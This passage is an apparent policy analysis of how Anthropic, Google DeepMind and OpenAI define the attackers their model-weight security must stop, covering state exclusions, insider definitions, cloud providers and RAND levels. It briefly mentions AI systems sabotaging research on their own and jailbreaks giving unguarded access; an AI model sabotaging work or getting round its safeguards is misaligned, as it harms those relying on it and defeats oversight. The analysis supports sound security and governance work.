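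### Does the reason for the exclusions hold?

Anthropic excluded the targeted state programmes and the ten or so non-state groups because it expected further testing to confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". This testing was the follow-up assessment against its next threshold, which for weapons was CBRN-4. A state with its own expert teams already has the knowledge that the graduate described in CBRN-3 lacks, so a model that helps the graduate may be of little use to the state.

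This is a good reason if the thief wants the model for its own weapons work. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 against the CBRN-4 threshold also somewhat support this reason.

The stated reason for the exclusions covers only what the thief could do with the model, so it fails if the thief passes the weights on. Even if a state-backed group learned nothing about biology from the model, it could still sell it, leak it, or lose it to another thief. The graduate could then use a copy without safeguards. Anthropic knew about this possibility, since one of its seven threat variants involves a stolen copy that someone else has made widely available.

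The day after the launch, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly argued in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) that as models become more valuable, people will want to steal them for reasons unrelated to weapons. A stolen model could then spread widely, and its users would get better at drawing out what it can do.

Anthropic wrote in its policy's change log that large numbers of people are more likely to get unguarded access through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Its security standard is also meant to protect against criminal gangs, the groups most likely to sell a stolen model. A state that stole a model would probably prefer to keep it secret, because releasing it would expose the theft and give rivals the same advantage.

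The cost of running a stolen model is a weaker defence. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 report that is the source of the security scale Google DeepMind uses, concluded that abusing a stolen model is "eminently feasible". The thief needs computing power and knowledge of how the model is built, though the weights may reveal some of that knowledge. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a US cent for about 750 words. A graduate might not own suitable hardware, but someone else could run the copy and charge for access.

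Anthropic can fix a jailbreak within days or weeks, but it can't recall a stolen copy of a model that is already on other people's computers. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

A rough calculation shows why a small chance of theft can matter. If jailbreaks are available one day in ten, attackers get about 36 days of unguarded access a year. Suppose a leaked copy would remain dangerous for three years (an invented figure). A 3.3% chance each year that someone steals and releases the weights would then add the same expected number of days. If jailbreaks are available only one day in 50, a 0.7% chance is enough. A stolen copy would also give full-quality answers, which a jailbroken model often doesn't.

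So Anthropic may be right that a jailbreak is a more likely route than theft, but still underestimate how much theft adds to the risk. A better reason for excluding states would be that they are unlikely to release what they steal, or that an AI company can't yet be expected to keep them out. Either reason would apply whether or not the model helps a state make weapons.

### The change on insiders before the launch

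Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded every state-compromised insider and all "sophisticated insiders", whether or not they worked for a state.

"Sophisticated" refers here to an insider's access, not skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Every other insider is basic, so an accountant without such access would be a basic insider even if they were an expert hacker.

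On its page of policy updates, Anthropic described the change as a "minor revision" to a footnote. In the change log, it explained that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk. The same security standard applied to a threshold for AI that can do AI research. For that threshold, Anthropic argued that the main danger was sabotage by the AI system itself, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

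Greenblatt objected to both the substance and the timing of the new exclusion. Anthropic had not said how many employees it covered or what was meant by systems that "process" weights. He thought the exclusion could cover a large share of the staff if that phrase included everyone who can work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. He also doubted that Anthropic could be well protected against organised cybercrime without meeting the old standard, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account.

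According to RAND (2024), protection against insiders also reduces the risk from outsiders who pose as employees or take control of their devices. Anthropic's standard still covers criminal groups, whichever account they use, but it no longer requires strong protection against insiders who misuse their own accounts.

Anthropic did have a control for this situation, which was that employees needed a second person's approval to access the weights. They also had to use a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission expired. The approval requirement would obstruct both a dishonest researcher and a criminal using that researcher's account, unless the approver was dishonest or careless.

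Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's protections had met the new standard but not the old one, which would mean the company had breached its policy before changing it. He had no direct evidence of this, and he suggested ways Anthropic could have complied, such as temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. The timing of the change is a fair reason to ask for an explanation, but it doesn't establish a breach.

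Despite his criticism, Greenblatt had some sympathy for the view that security matters less for CBRN-3, and he was more worried about the threshold for AI research. He also thought other companies had made weaker security commitments than Anthropic.

Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it would keep improving its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats", although its policy no longer required it to have solved the problem.

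### Are cloud companies' employees insiders?

The new definition led to a second dispute in November 2025. Claude runs in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also develop AI. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka (2025), who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that an executive at one of these companies could order a corporate espionage team to take the weights. He thought the team could get physical access to the machines and then extract the weights without much difficulty. Anthropic's list of thieves to stop includes corporate espionage teams, so Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy.

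Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where its models run and had made no exceptions for cloud providers. Anthropic likewise said in its activation report that outside partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders. But in a later message, Clinton pointed to the May exclusion of sophisticated insiders as the answer to Habryka's concerns.

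Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made that argument more fully. He said the scenario was outside the policy's scope because people at a cloud company with authorised access are insiders too, citing a US government definition. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft with AI at its current level.

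Habryka thought hardly anyone would read "insiders" that way. He had assumed the May change excluded 50 to 100 people, but he estimated 2,000 to 3,000 on Karnofsky's reading. Karnofsky answered that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders in this group, and that he didn't believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka replied that the policy refers to access to the systems, which is much broader than authorised access to the weights.

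Habryka has the better case on the wording, because Anthropic's list refers to "internal employees" and its footnote on insiders is attached to that phrase. Karnofsky may still be right about the risk. Habryka himself estimated only about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would think an attempt worthwhile in the following year, and he did not consider Anthropic's choice reckless. Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the next version.

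The exchange also clarified which attackers Anthropic had in mind. Karnofsky said he was mainly concerned about individual terrorists or small groups, and that keeping out "most opportunistic attackers" would be enough. Anthropic describes its baseline ASL-2 security in almost the same words. If that is all CBRN-3 requires, Anthropic's promise to withstand organised criminals and corporate spies goes well beyond what the threat requires. But Karnofsky's view, like the policy's reason for excluding states, holds only if the thief and the weapon-maker are the same person or close associates.

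### Google DeepMind and RAND's security levels

Google DeepMind did not say in its model card for Deep Think who it expected to steal the model weights. It said only that its security was already "aligned with RAND SL2", the second of RAND's five security levels, so RAND's definitions are the best guide to the attackers it had in mind.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at leading AI companies, to help develop the scale. It defined each level by the attackers a system should be able to stop. The figures for people, time and money come from RAND's descriptions of those attackers.

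| RAND level | Attacker's resources | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One person with broad security skills, several weeks and up to $10,000, without existing access to the organisation | Many professional hackers working alone; capable groups making untargeted or low-priority attacks |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million, with major hacking infrastructure; or an insider, usually with far fewer resources | Leading criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |

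Level 2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Serious efforts by states are also well beyond level 2. RAND's level 4 covers the standard operations of leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, and level 5 covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable ones.

Anthropic's list therefore goes well beyond level 2. Most of the outsiders Anthropic promises to stop, including organised criminals, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, are RAND's examples for level 3. But Anthropic falls short of level 3 on insiders. RAND includes disgruntled employees without exempting those who have access to the weights, and one of its main recommendations for level 3 is to give fewer people that access.

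A commitment to level 2 is a minimum, so it doesn't show that Google DeepMind's models were easier to steal than Anthropic's. Google DeepMind wrote in 2026 that its security may often exceed the levels it recommends. It also said it follows RAND's goals for each level, not RAND's detailed lists of measures. RAND allows this because it intended the measures as suggestions, but outsiders then can't use the lists to check whether Google DeepMind has reached level 2.

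Level 2 suits the attacker in Google DeepMind's CBRN threshold, because a low-resourced actor probably couldn't pay for an operation by ten professionals. But someone who can steal the weights could give them to such an actor, so Google DeepMind's choice has the same weakness as Anthropic's exclusion of states.

### OpenAI's general terms

OpenAI was the least specific of the three. In its system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, it called the people who might steal its models or other sensitive information "adversaries" and "a bad actor". Either term could mean a lone hacker, a dishonest employee or an intelligence agency.

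The security controls in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are no more precise about who might steal the model weights. OpenAI organised them by type of protection, such as managing access and building several layers of defence. It did not list the attackers that a model at the High level must withstand, or adopt a RAND security level that would imply such a list.

There are reasonable arguments for not publishing a list of attackers. The list can tell thieves where a company expects to be weak, and a detailed one can lead to disputes about definitions, as happened to Anthropic. But Greenblatt and Habryka could criticise Anthropic's standard in detail only because Anthropic had published it. Nobody could show that OpenAI had broken a promise to protect its weights from corporate spies, for example, because OpenAI never said whether it had made one.

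OpenAI was more specific about what a thief might want, singling out the helpful-only version of its model. Stealing that version would save the thief the work of removing the model's refusals.

The three positions in the summer of 2025 were as follows.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it described the thief | A list of groups inside and outside its standard | "Adversaries" and "a bad actor" | No thief named; security aligned with RAND level 2 |
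| Strongest outsiders it committed to stopping | Organised criminals, terrorist organisations and corporate spies | Not specified | By RAND's definition, one capable hacker with weeks to spend and up to $10,000 |
| Insiders | Only those without access to systems that process the weights | Scope not specified | Not part of RAND level 2 |
| States that target the company | Excluded | Not specified | Not part of RAND level 2 |

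### State-level theft in 2026

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework is the most explicit about states. In April, the company raised the recommended security for its CBRN threshold to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's level 2. Possible measures include background checks, insider-risk teams, and exercises that simulate advanced hacking groups.

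The company did not go as far as RAND's level 3. It said a leak could be highly damaging because some CBRN threats are hard to defend against. But it thought the actors who would gain most from the model, those with low to medium resources, were unlikely to be capable of a theft at that level. This explanation again treats the thief and the user as the same person, even though the new measures would also help against thieves with no interest in weapons.

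In its section on cyber attacks, Google DeepMind wrote that well-resourced state actors might want to steal a model that is very good at hacking, but it recommended the same level 2+ for such a model. It reasoned that automated defences and other adaptations could limit the harm, and that stronger security would slow innovation. It recommended level 4, the first RAND level meant to withstand the standard operations of leading state hackers, only for a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams. It stressed that the whole industry would have to adopt level 4 for such a model.

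The recommendations also let Google DeepMind accept weaker security if other publicly available models have similar abilities and less protection, or if it decides that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. The first exception is reasonable, since a thief gains little from stealing what is already available elsewhere, but it also means that one careless competitor could lower the standard for everyone.

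Anthropic's position on states is harder to reconcile with its 2025 reasoning. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic has committed to at least ASL-3 protections, which include security controls, at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Other measures that Anthropic had promised to take by itself became recommendations for the whole industry.

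"At least" allows for stronger security, but if the ASL-3 standard still has its 2025 scope, this commitment doesn't require Anthropic to stop a state that targets it. Anthropic's reason for that limit in 2025 was that it expected the model to be of little help to such a state. That reason is much weaker given Anthropic's June 2026 view that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

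OpenAI's strongest reason to plan for theft by states now comes from cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level in that field, and by Google DeepMind's reasoning, a well-resourced state might want to steal such a model. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI left the safeguards for Critical models to be decided later and did not say whether it would commit to stopping a state.
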